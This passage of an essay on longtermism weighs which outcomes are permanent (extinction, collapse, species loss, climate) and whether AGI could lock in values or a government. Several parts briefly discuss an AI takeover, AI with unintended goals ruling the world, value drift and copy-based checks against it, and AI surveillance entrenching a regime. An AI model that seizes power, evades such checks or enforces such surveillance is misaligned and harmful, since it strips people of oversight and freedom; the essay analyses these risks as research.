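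If one of these could appear in any century, competition is itself temporary. If none ever appears, the outcome of competition may still be predictable. Hanson suggests that in a stable universe, competition between decentralised groups might make the "fittest" values the most common. He also guesses that values would converge much faster under central powers strong enough to regulate competition. Karnofsky describes a possible galaxy full of digital beings that do little except strive for resources. Individual powers might rise and fall there indefinitely while the same kind of being stayed in charge. Competition would keep the future open only if the winning traits kept changing, and on a long enough timescale this might depend on new inventions never running out.

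Karnofsky also allows for "true dynamism", in which events stay unpredictable and important. People might have to protect such a world with measures to prevent both lock-in and runaway competition. He argues that setting it up could then be the most important development of all time, since either one might otherwise have determined how civilisation developed across the galaxy.

### How much would be settled?

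*How can we influence the long-term future?* assumes for the sake of argument that the struggle between value systems eventually reaches a steady state, but says it is unclear whether this will happen. The question is hard partly because different features of a civilisation may settle at different times. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists values, institutions and the distribution of resources as things this century might lock in. If star systems were easy to defend, for instance, their first owners might keep them for ever but later change their minds about what to do with them.

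Suppose that each century has a 0.3 per cent chance of fixing the distribution of resources, a 0.1 per cent chance of fixing institutions and a 0.01 per cent chance of fixing values, and that these chances are independent. After 100,000 years, at least one of the three is fixed in 98 per cent of histories. All three are fixed in only 6 per cent, and values are still open in 90 per cent. It would be fair to say either that history has almost certainly settled or that it almost certainly hasn't, depending on which features the speaker cares about.

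The absorbing-state argument implies that some permanent outcome is likely, as long as the hazards don't shrink too fast. It doesn't show that there are only a few such outcomes, because h is the total hazard, however many states share it. If 2,000 different regimes divided the 0.2 per cent hazard of lock-in equally, the table above would not change, but no single regime would have more than a one-in-3,000 chance of being the final one. The argument also doesn't show that the outcomes differ in value. All 2,000 regimes could be equally good, and then it wouldn't matter which one lasted for ever.

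## Which disasters would be permanent and which only long?

Extinction is the standard example of a permanent outcome because it leaves nobody to reverse it. Many people therefore think extinction would still matter in a million years, even if they doubt that anything else we do will.

Human extinction would permanently end humanity, but this part of the universe would stay without a civilisation only if nothing else ever built one here. The usual longtermist case for preventing extinction assumes that nothing else would.

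### Would anything take our place?

MacAskill questions this assumption in Forethought's 2025 series *Better Futures*. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would develop high intelligence, a culture that accumulates knowledge, and the technology to rebuild civilisation. If none did, or if all life on Earth died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent.

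He expects a successor species because the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, an estimate for which he cites his own book, *What We Owe the Future*. He also cites two papers on aliens. In one, Olson uses the self-indication assumption, roughly the rule that our existence favours theories on which there are many observers. In the other, Robin Hanson and three colleagues try to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so these estimates depend heavily on how we should reason from our own existence.

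If both chances are exactly 50 per cent, nothing replaces humanity in a quarter of cases. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then raises the chance of any civilisation here by only a quarter of a point. In MacAskill's example, preventing extinction might be worth 75 per cent less than it seemed if replacement civilisations would be as good as ours on average.

More generally, let r be the chance of a replacement and q its average value as a fraction of ours. Preventing extinction is then worth 1 − rq of what it would be worth if nothing could replace us. With r at 75 per cent, replacements half as good as us reduce the value to 62.5 per cent. If they are a third better than us, the value is zero, and if they are better still, it is negative. So anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future has to believe that our replacements wouldn't be much better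 than we are. (This leaves out the people whom the disaster would kill, who are reason enough to prevent it.)

The calculation also needs the chance that aliens would replace humanity if no successor evolved on Earth, which may be lower than the overall chance of aliens. If intelligence evolves easily, both kinds of replacement are likely, and if it hardly ever evolves, both are unlikely. Suppose these two possibilities are equally probable. In the easy case, a successor species has a 90 per cent chance and aliens have an 80 per cent chance, while in the hard case the chances are 10 and 20 per cent. Each kind of replacement then has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that neither happens is 37 per cent, not the 25 per cent we would get by multiplying the overall chances.

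MacAskill adds that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also seriously threaten the planet's long-term habitability. An AI that killed everyone, however, would probably go on to build its own civilisation and would plausibly keep aliens out. The far future would then not be empty, so the long-term case for preventing an AI takeover depends on the AI's civilisation being worse than ours. MacAskill uses this against people who think extinction is the only thing we can usefully influence. If they are willing to judge an AI civilisation worse than a human one, he sees no strong reason for them to refuse to compare different human civilisations.

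### How hard is it for intelligence to evolve?

The main argument against a successor species comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983 he noted that humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and he took the planet's habitable lifetime to be about 10 billion years, the lifetime of the Sun. The closeness of the two figures is odd because evolution and the burning of stars seem unrelated.

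Carter considered how long intelligent life would take to evolve on average if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely. If it took far less than 10 billion years, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a coincidence. He concluded that it takes far longer, so on most planets the star dies before intelligence evolves. On the few where it evolves in time, it tends to appear late in the time available.

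He explained the long wait by proposing that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps". His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a step as hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time".

If n hard steps have to happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time t grows roughly as t^n. With four steps, half of the planets that complete them all do so in the final 16 per cent of their habitable period. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) says that the last step comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the period. Carter's figures put us a little under halfway through, which fits one hard step. If the Earth has only about a billion habitable years left, we are 80 per cent of the way through, which fits four. Newer estimates of up to 1.86 billion years would reduce the number of steps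 to between two and three.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge the argument in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ only by a factor of two or three, which fits the model's prediction of roughly even spacing.

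But something can happen only once without being improbable. The first organisms to make a breakthrough may fill the available niche and keep others from repeating it, or change the environment so much that it can't happen again. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began. Or the breakthrough may have happened several times and left no trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts only once, until they found an amoeba whose ancestors had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. It has only three known living species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about it.

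Mills and colleagues have another explanation for our late arrival. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The air has reliably held that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9 per cent of the Earth's history. On this account, humans came late because the chemical and geological changes that made the planet suitable were slow, rather than because of luck. They say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but haven't falsified it.

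Watson accepts that the planet caused long delays and builds them into the model. If the Earth needed 1.5 billion years in total to respond to earlier steps, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. He still counts photosynthesis and probably complex cells as unlikely. He thinks the combination of traits that separates humans from our close relatives was unlikely too, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

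If photosynthesis, complex cells and animals survive us, evolution would only have to repeat the final step, from animals to intelligent life, to produce a successor species. Intelligent life could therefore be extremely rare in the universe and still have a good chance of evolving a second time on Earth.

Suppose that, on a planet that already has animals, a technological species appears on average once every 500 million years. The chance of another within the next billion years is then 86 per cent. If the average wait is 10 billion years, the chance is under 10 per cent. If the Earth lasts another billion years, MacAskill's estimate requires a chance above 50 per cent in that time, and so an average wait of less than about 1.4 billion years. We can't infer the right figure from our own appearance, because we could ask the question only if a technological species had appeared at least once.

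Evidence from other animals gives MacAskill some support. Crows make and use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and octopuses solve problems although their last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny worm. Mills and colleagues find no single trait behind human technology that other species clearly lack. Human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives before *Homo sapiens* took over the niche, in which case our extinction might reopen it. But these abilities may be common and the full combination very rare, and no experiment has shown how often the abilities lead to the combination.

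Telescopes might settle part of the dispute. The 2025 *Science Advances* version of *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model* predicts that, if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common on Earth-like planets of the right age. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find any. But oxygen elsewhere would only show that photosynthesis evolves easily. To learn whether animals tend to evolve into species that build technology, astronomers would have to find signs of technology.

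A permanent human regime could be a more lasting loss than human extinction. If humanity died out, other species would have perhaps a billion years in which they could build a civilisation of their own, whereas a surviving regime could prevent them from ever doing so.

### How likely are natural causes to wipe us out?

The chance of a successor depends on what kills us. An asteroid big enough to destroy humanity would kill many other species too, but a virus might affect only people. So it matters how much of the risk comes from nature.

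Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. At a risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000. These limits cover every natural danger, including any that a list of known dangers would miss.

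Over 200 years, a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year adds up to 1.4 per cent, and a risk of 1 in 87,000 to 0.2 per cent. The longer record of our genus would give about 0.02 per cent. These are upper limits, and the true figures may be much lower.

The obvious objection is survivorship bias. If a species needs a long time to develop science, every scientist will look back on a long history of survival, however dangerous that history was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction rates had been very high, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast. If a species typically lasted 1,000 years and would typically take a million years to develop science, the rare species that succeeded would usually have done so within about 1,000 years. Its scientists would therefore look back on a short history. Our history is long, which counts against such a high extinction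 rate.

This reply fails if science always takes at least about 195,000 years to develop. Every species that developed it would then have a long survival record, so we could learn almost nothing about the risk from that record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed minimum implausible. Artwork and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If the timing could vary that much between groups, it seems overconfident to rule out science developing much earlier.

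They also compare their ceilings with evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. Fossils suggest that mammal species die out at a rate of at most about 1.8 per million species per year, well below either ceiling. There have been only 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, including the smaller ones. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen every 17,000 years, which is worryingly often, but people in South Africa appear to have thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

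These ceilings don't cover nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, because our ancestors didn't face them. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his odds imply an extinction risk in 1962 of at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest ceiling for natural risks. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how easily human-made risks could exceed natural ones.

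People can also make natural dangers worse. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for an attack and retaliate. Given the ceilings on natural risk, anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out in any given year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

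If a natural process has long been doing the same thing as a human activity, the record of survival so far limits how dangerous that activity can be. For example, cosmic rays cause collisions similar to those in particle accelerators, and would trigger any Earth-destroying disaster at least 1,000 times as often. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* argues that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than about once in a billion years, so the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion a year. No natural process gives us a similar record for nuclear war.

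### Would people rebuild after a collapse?

A disaster could kill most people without causing extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that an extinction-level catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across the wide range of environments where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. Bostrom imagines a disease that infects 95 per cent of the world's population and kills everyone it infects. Humanity would survive if a few groups isolated themselves in time. He calls such a collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", though he adds that morally we should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad.

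He expects survivors to rebuild mainly because it is hard to imagine a collapse with no recovery, which is weaker support than evidence that recovery would happen. Past collapses don't settle the question either, because they were all local.

Population is probably the easiest problem, unless very few people are left. If 95 per cent of today's roughly eight billion people died, 400 million would remain, twice as many as were alive in the year 1 by Bostrom's figures. At 1 per cent growth a year, the population would return to eight billion in three centuries. Between the beginning of farming and the year 1, it grew by only about 0.05 per cent a year, and at that pace recovery would take about 6,500 years. A thousand survivors would need around 30,000 years to reach a billion, and one bad winter or epidemic might kill them all first.

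Knowledge could be harder to restore. Bostrom defines technology as useful information that people pass on through culture, including techniques and institutions as well as machines. A book on metallurgy is little help to people who can't read it, and most workers today know only a small part of any production process. Whole regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods. But survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked. They could keep crops and animals bred over thousands of years, take apart machines left in the ruins, and start out knowing that vaccines and electricity are possible.

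Even without those advantages, people took only about 10,000 years to get from farming to industry. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that it isn't especially difficult to invent. Industry began only once, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to invent, because it spread so quickly that no other society had time to invent it separately. Biologists face the same uncertainty about animals and complex cells. Bostrom allows that if history were run again, there might be a slow trickle of inventions instead of an Industrial Revolution, which would delay recovery but not necessarily prevent it.

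Fuel is the strongest reason to think a second attempt at industrialization might be harder than the first. Early industry relied on coal that people could dig out with simple tools, and we have already burned much of the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. New deposits take millions of years to form. Bostrom reports that Jared Diamond, who has studied why societies collapse, lists energy shortages among the new dangers to present and future societies. If a society collapsed for lack of energy, its successors would face the same shortage.

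Plenty of coal is left, some of it near the surface, and a smaller population after a collapse would need less. Survivors could also burn charcoal, use water and wind power, and reuse steel, copper and aluminium that had already been refined. These substitutes might support only slow growth, and the longer we keep using fossil fuels before a collapse, the more survivors would have to depend on these substitutes. But a lack of cheap fuel would make recovery impossible only if every other route to an industrial economy also failed. Recovery seems likely if millions of people survive and can still farm, and much less certain if only a few isolated groups are left.

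### How could a temporary collapse do permanent harm?

If Earth's history were compressed into a year, a recovery that took 10,000 years would last only 70 seconds. But the survivors would face natural dangers throughout. At an extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, they would have an 11 per cent chance of dying out before they finished rebuilding. At 1 in 870,000, the chance would be about 1 per cent. These figures suit survivors better than us because they are based on ancestors who were also few and had no modern medicine. They leave out any dangers the collapse itself left behind, such as a damaged climate or a disease still spreading.

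If the survivors did rebuild, they would eventually have to develop dangerous technologies again. Suppose each attempt to get through an industrial age carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. A civilisation that needs only one attempt has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If it collapses late in that attempt and has to start again, it may face the full risk twice, which would reduce its overall chance to 64 per cent. The survivors might learn from the disaster and be more careful the second time, or they might be poorer and more inclined to fight.

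A collapse could also change who rebuilds and what they value. The survivors might come from a few remote places or from a single well-armed group, and even if they began with our values, their descendants might not share them after several thousand years. This change could be good or bad, and its effects would be permanent if the new civilisation later found a way to stop its values from changing.

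Forethought gives an example of how early values could shape the very distant future. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States led the development of superintelligent AI and built those values into permanent institutions, the founders' influence would also become permanent. A collapse before then would remove that influence, even if a new civilisation later became as rich and populous as the old one.

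### What about lost species and a warmer climate?

The loss of a species is as permanent as human extinction. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* lists about 543 vertebrate species that have disappeared since 1900. In its scenario, those now close to extinction also disappear by 2050, bringing the total to 1,058. At the natural rate, only nine would have died out in those 150 years. The paper estimates that the same losses would naturally take 11,700 years, but its own rate of nine per 150 years implies about 17,600.

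An extinct species won't evolve again, though new ones will. Life took about ten million years to recover from the worst mass extinction, far longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. MacAskill counts preventing the extinction of a species among past actions with lasting effects. But losing a bird on a remote island may hardly affect the long-run future of civilisation, while losing the insects that pollinate our crops could affect it more.

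Climate change can also last far longer than recorded history without being permanent. Recovery from the warming 56 million years ago took 200,000 years. Bostrom thinks the economic effects of climate change this century will be small compared with those of growth. He cites the Stern Review, a report for the British government, which estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as permanently cutting consumption per person by 5 to 20 per cent. Output per person rose by about 860 per cent in the twentieth century, so even with a fifth less output, people in 2000 would have been more than seven times as rich as in 1900.

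This comparison assumes that growth continues and that warming stays within the range economists studied. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a rough 2009 suggestion of a 1 per cent chance of 20 degrees of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for people. Climate change could also have permanent effects by contributing to a war, a collapse or the loss of species, though the climate would eventually recover.

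| Disaster | How long it lasts | How it could permanently change the future of civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | For ever, though another species might build a civilisation within hundreds of millions of years | Nothing replaces us, or something much worse does |
| Global collapse | From a few centuries to tens of thousands of years, if survivors rebuild | Survivors die out, or rebuild with different values that later become fixed |
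| Loss of other species | For ever for each species; about 10 million years for life to recover from the worst mass extinction | People lose species that they can't live without |
| Climate change | About 200,000 years in the ancient case | Warming causes extinction, or a collapse with lasting effects |

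## Could values or a government be made permanent?

No government has come close to lasting a million years, so anyone who thinks one could has to explain what would be different. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI systems could pursue almost any chosen goal for that long or longer. Much of their argument is about removing the causes that ended earlier governments.

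### Why have governments ended?

Foreign powers have ended many governments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

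Leaders also die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, which suggests most lose power for other reasons first. Ageing would matter much more for a ruler safe from coups and invasions.

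New technology can change what people value. Farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Many governments have fallen to coups and revolutions, sometimes because the soldiers who could have defended them joined in or stood aside.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that all of these causes of collapse could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems don't age, there may eventually be nothing left to invent, and automated soldiers with the right goals wouldn't mutiny. Past governments had none of these protections, so how long they lasted is weak evidence of how long a government with all of them would last.

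But a government would have to guard against all four causes to become permanent. Suppose that each cause brings down a government once in 400 years on average. Together they give it an expected lifetime of 100 years, and removing three of them extends this only to 400. To expect to last a million years, a government would have to reduce the combined risk from every cause, including any that nobody has thought of, to one in a million a year.

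### What has lasted longest?

Customs and religions have often outlived governments. In India, many castes have married almost entirely among themselves for thousands of years. The geneticist David Reich found that caste groups in the same village typically differ two to three times as much genetically as northern and southern Europeans do. A hymn in the Rig Veda, from the second millennium BC, describes castes of priests, warriors, farmers and labourers. Caste lasted without a permanent ruler, probably because families enforced the rules on their own children.

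MacAskill claims that values show "early plasticity, later rigidity", like molten glass that sets as it cools. Persson and Savulescu's *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024) gives the example of early Christian attitudes to practices such as circumcision and infanticide. What Christians would think of these practices may once have been an open question, but their attitudes then stayed fixed for well over a thousand years. The Crooked Timber review *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls MacAskill's claim contentious.

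One reason to doubt it is that we mostly notice the customs that survived. Suppose customs never become more rigid, and half of the remaining ones disappear every 300 years. About one in a thousand would still last 3,000 years, so if there were several thousand at the start, a few would be that old today. Caste may have survived by chance like these, or it may have become harder to change over time, and we can't tell which from its age alone.

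Rulers have often tried to entrench values by force. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass and was executing Catholics. MacAskill cites these cases in his Forethought essay as evidence that people in power want to entrench their values. Unlike the destruction of the Cathars, Mary's policy could last only if her successor kept it, which suggests that it is easier to destroy a set of values permanently than to preserve one.

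Even the oldest of these examples is weak evidence about permanence, because a custom that is 3,000 years old has lasted only 0.3 per cent of a million years.

### Could a goal be stored without errors?

Customs can change because each generation has to learn them from the last. Writing helps preserve them, but it records too little. We can still read the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it about moral problems that new technology has created.

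Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing whole minds instead. These could be digital copies of human brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time learning exactly what an institution's founders wanted, including in unusual cases. Officials could then ask these minds for rulings. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them about the US Constitution. The founders' goal could be almost anything, from a ban on certain weapons to reverence for a particular religion.

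Digital data can decay, but keeping several copies makes losing the data much less likely. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing between checks, and each check restores all copies to whatever most of them contain. With three copies, the data are lost only if at least two fail between the same two checks. The chance of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three have to fail, which happens about once in 100,000 checks.

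Five copies aren't enough for a million years of daily checks, because the majority would fail about 3,600 times. But each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly 30 times less likely, so with 13 copies the chance of even one failure in a million years is about 0.6 per cent.

Real hardware is far more reliable than this. A calculation in the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* uses an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day. At that rate, a single bit stored once would have a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a billion years unchanged. If a computer stored every bit three times and corrected it daily, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would still pick up a million or more errors in that time. With five copies of every bit, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that the whole petabyte would survive without an error. Keeping five copies at each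 of five sites, to protect against accidents such as earthquakes, would require 25 times the original storage.

A commenter objected that this much redundancy might weaken a civilisation that had to compete with others. One of the paper's authors replied that only a few crucial files would need it, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

All these figures assume that the copies fail independently. If something damages every copy at once in one check out of 10,000, adding copies can't bring the failure rate below one in 10,000. Keeping the copies far apart protects them from local accidents, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

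### Could the values drift anyway?

Error correction can keep a stored mind intact, but someone still has to carry out its wishes. Human officials have wishes of their own, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would give the work to AI systems. They admit that nobody has solved the problem of giving an advanced AI the goals its builders intend, but they think a permanent government would only have to solve an easier version. AI about as capable as a human would be enough, its goals could differ slightly from the founders', and a government without rivals could use slow and expensive methods. If people build powerful AI without solving the problem, they expect that AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up ruling the world.

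Even if an AI starts with the right goals, they might still change, because it has to keep learning about the world and its values may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which is partly why new experiences can shift them. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that there are many good reasons to doubt that an AI could keep its values in a separate part that learning never changed, as some people imagine.

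The main safeguard in *AGI and Lock-in* is to keep an unchanged copy of the original AI in storage. For each important or doubtful case, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the case and ask it to decide. The institution would also reset its working AI systems often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, so that no system had long to drift unnoticed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that treating minds this way could be seriously wrong if they can be harmed. An unscrupulous government might therefore find it easier to make itself permanent than a decent one would.

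An unchanged original knows nothing about the present. Suppose the founders guarantee one vote to every person, and 10,000 years later people can make digital copies of themselves. The original has to learn what these copies are like before it can decide whether they may vote, and what it learns might change its view of voting. Hanson's remark that software rots fits this case, because an old program still does exactly what it always did, but the world it was written for no longer exists.

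Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest explaining such a case to many fresh copies, with the arguments in a different order each time. If the verdict depends on the order, something other than the founders' values is influencing it. They also suggest giving a less informed copy a fair summary of a better-informed copy's conclusion, and asking whether that conclusion breaks a rule the original never wanted broken.

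These checks work better against random drift than against a mistake that every copy shares. In the discussion of the paper, a commenter imagines a civilisation devoted to creating as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a more efficient way to do this, but the argument exploits a flaw in how all the systems reason. If every copy makes the same mistake, a majority vote of a thousand copies is no safer than asking one. The author who replied broadly agreed. He thought that a civilisation could improve its reasoning by repeating it under many different conditions, but that whether it reached the right answer would remain an open question.

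A government could avoid dangerous arguments by banning philosophy, or by halting technological progress so that no new kinds of cases arose. The commenter doubts that it could stop one without the other, because new technology often raises philosophical questions. Complete stagnation is probably the most reliable method, which is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. But a civilisation that stopped too early might never learn how to leave Earth before the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable.

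Stagnation would also sacrifice much of what a civilisation could achieve. The commenter points out that if the only way to make its values permanent wasted 99 per cent of that potential, the loss would matter more than whether it was technically possible. Most people would then have a good reason not to do it, but a ruler who cared only about keeping power might accept the loss.

### Could anyone overthrow it?

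Natural disasters would rarely threaten an institution that already dominated the whole world economically and militarily. Ord estimates the chance that they will cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century at about 1 in 10,000, and a civilisation that faced that risk every century would last a million years on average. A civilisation run by AI should last longer, because AI wouldn't catch human diseases or need crops, and it could use nuclear power or stored energy during the years of darkness after a large asteroid impact.

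Its human subjects would also threaten it less than people threaten governments today. If machines did all the essential work, people couldn't bring the government down by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and it could assign an AI to watch each of them.

Such surveillance would have been unaffordable in 2022. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, or more, then cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times world economic output at the time. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. The yearly cost would fall to about $20 trillion after two decades at the slowest rate, or to about $2 trillion after one decade at the fastest.

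The government might not need to watch everyone, as long as it could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping to parts of space it didn't control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about computer security, because a hacker might be able to do worldwide damage to a highly centralised system.

The bigger difficulty is that this part of the argument assumes a single power is already dominant. Hanson doubts that any single power will take over. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most sources of change, but that competition between societies seems the least likely to be removed. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one of its authors agreed that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice.

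Karnofsky describes two ways the competition might end. If AI greatly speeds up science, a country that is a few months ahead could gain what amounts to a lead of several centuries and dominate the rest. Or the major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy.

Such an agreement would need enforcing. Rivals might design AI systems together and arm them to punish anyone who broke the terms, but each side would have to trust machines that its enemies had helped to build. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard this could be. Contestants had to write warhead inspection software that looked legitimate to expert judges but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear warhead.

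Competition could also stop mattering if nobody could conquer anybody else. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, who remained hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships that could reach them. But that protection ended when navigation improved, and castles and trenches also favoured defenders only for a time. A defensive advantage could be permanent only if it still held after every important weapon had been invented.

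Assadi offers a way to estimate the chance that nothing will restrain competition. If there is a 50 per cent chance that no world government will form, a 50 per cent chance that strong coordination will then fail too, and a 50 per cent chance that defenders will have no strong advantage either, the chance that all three restraints will be missing is 12.5 per cent. The 50 per cent figures are only illustrative, but to get the result below 1 per cent, someone would have to be very confident in at least one of the restraints.

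### Could values last without a world government?

MacAskill describes several ways values could persist without depending on a single government. One is for the people who hold them to stay alive. He imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. The regime might therefore be less stable than MacAskill supposes.

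Even if people still died, they could design their successors. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually progresses because older scientists die, and MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morality. If parents could choose their children's values, and if most new minds were AI systems built to order, this source of change might disappear, and a dictator wouldn't need to spy on subjects designed to support him.

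People might also learn to modify their own minds directly. A religious zealot could choose never to doubt again, and an extremist could prove his loyalty to a party by making it irrevocable. MacAskill thinks the practice could spread to more moderate people through social pressure. For example, they might be pressed to adopt an unshakeable hatred of views their community found repugnant. This would answer Hanson's objection that individuals change their values over a lifetime, but only for people who chose to fix theirs.

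The same tools could also speed up change. Parents could design children unlike any before, and people bored with their personalities could try new ones. Groups that froze their values would lose influence if groups that kept adapting did better. So making values permanent with these tools would probably also require some protection from competition, through either a world government or a strong advantage for defenders.

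MacAskill thinks space could provide that advantage, if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. Launching small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies might take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours, so settlement could begin soon after the technology existed. The star systems might go to whoever arrived first, or to whoever was richest when they were auctioned. Strong defences would do more to keep these owners in power than to keep their values from changing.

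Distance could also make values harder to preserve. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a question sent from one side to the other would take 200,000 years to get an answer. Settlements that can't consult each other might develop different values, as human colonies have. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that settlements wouldn't need to communicate if each expedition carried its own error-corrected copy of the original values. The settlers could also bring a predetermined procedure for resolving any differences if they met later.

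This reply works for each settlement separately, but there could be a great many settlements. If a million each had a 1 per cent chance of abandoning the original values, about 10,000 would do so. When defence is easy, those 10,000 control only their own territory, and the other 99 per cent keep the original values. But when attack is easy, a single settlement that turned to conquest might take over the rest.

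### Could a short hold on power become permanent?

A government could start with only a short period of security and still last a million years. Under MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", it would use each secure period to gain another twice as long. Seventeen such periods, starting with one of 10 years, would total 1.3 million years.

If the chance of getting through each stage is 90 per cent, the chance of getting through all 17 is 0.9^17, or about 17 per cent. Lasting a billion years takes 27 stages, which lowers the chance to about 6 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting through 17 stages, a government would need about a 99.4 per cent chance of getting through each one.

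Even a steady 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage gets harder to maintain, because the stages keep getting longer. In the first stage, that allows a risk of about 1 per cent a year. In the seventeenth, which lasts 655,360 years, the yearly risk has to be about one in six million. A government might achieve the early reductions in risk by automating its army or settling its disputes with other powers, but later it would have to eliminate dangers so rare that nobody had ever seen them.

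On the other hand, a 17 per cent chance of success is high if there are many attempts. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one lasts 1.3 million years is 84 per cent. This assumes that another attempt is possible after every failure, which might not be true if a regime ended in a catastrophic war.

Proceeding gradually would also make it easier to begin. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a government could spread the cost over time, use technology invented after it started, and postpone deciding which values to make permanent. They think many people would want some extra stability after the invention of AGI simply to stay safe. If AI made politics and technology change much faster, a person might live through as many wars and revolutions as now happen in many lifetimes. Once people had paid for institutions to prevent this, making them last far longer might cost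 little more.

### Is permanence feasible or likely?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think there is a solid case that a society could store its values and withstand disruption. They are less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing the original goals, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent that this is feasible.

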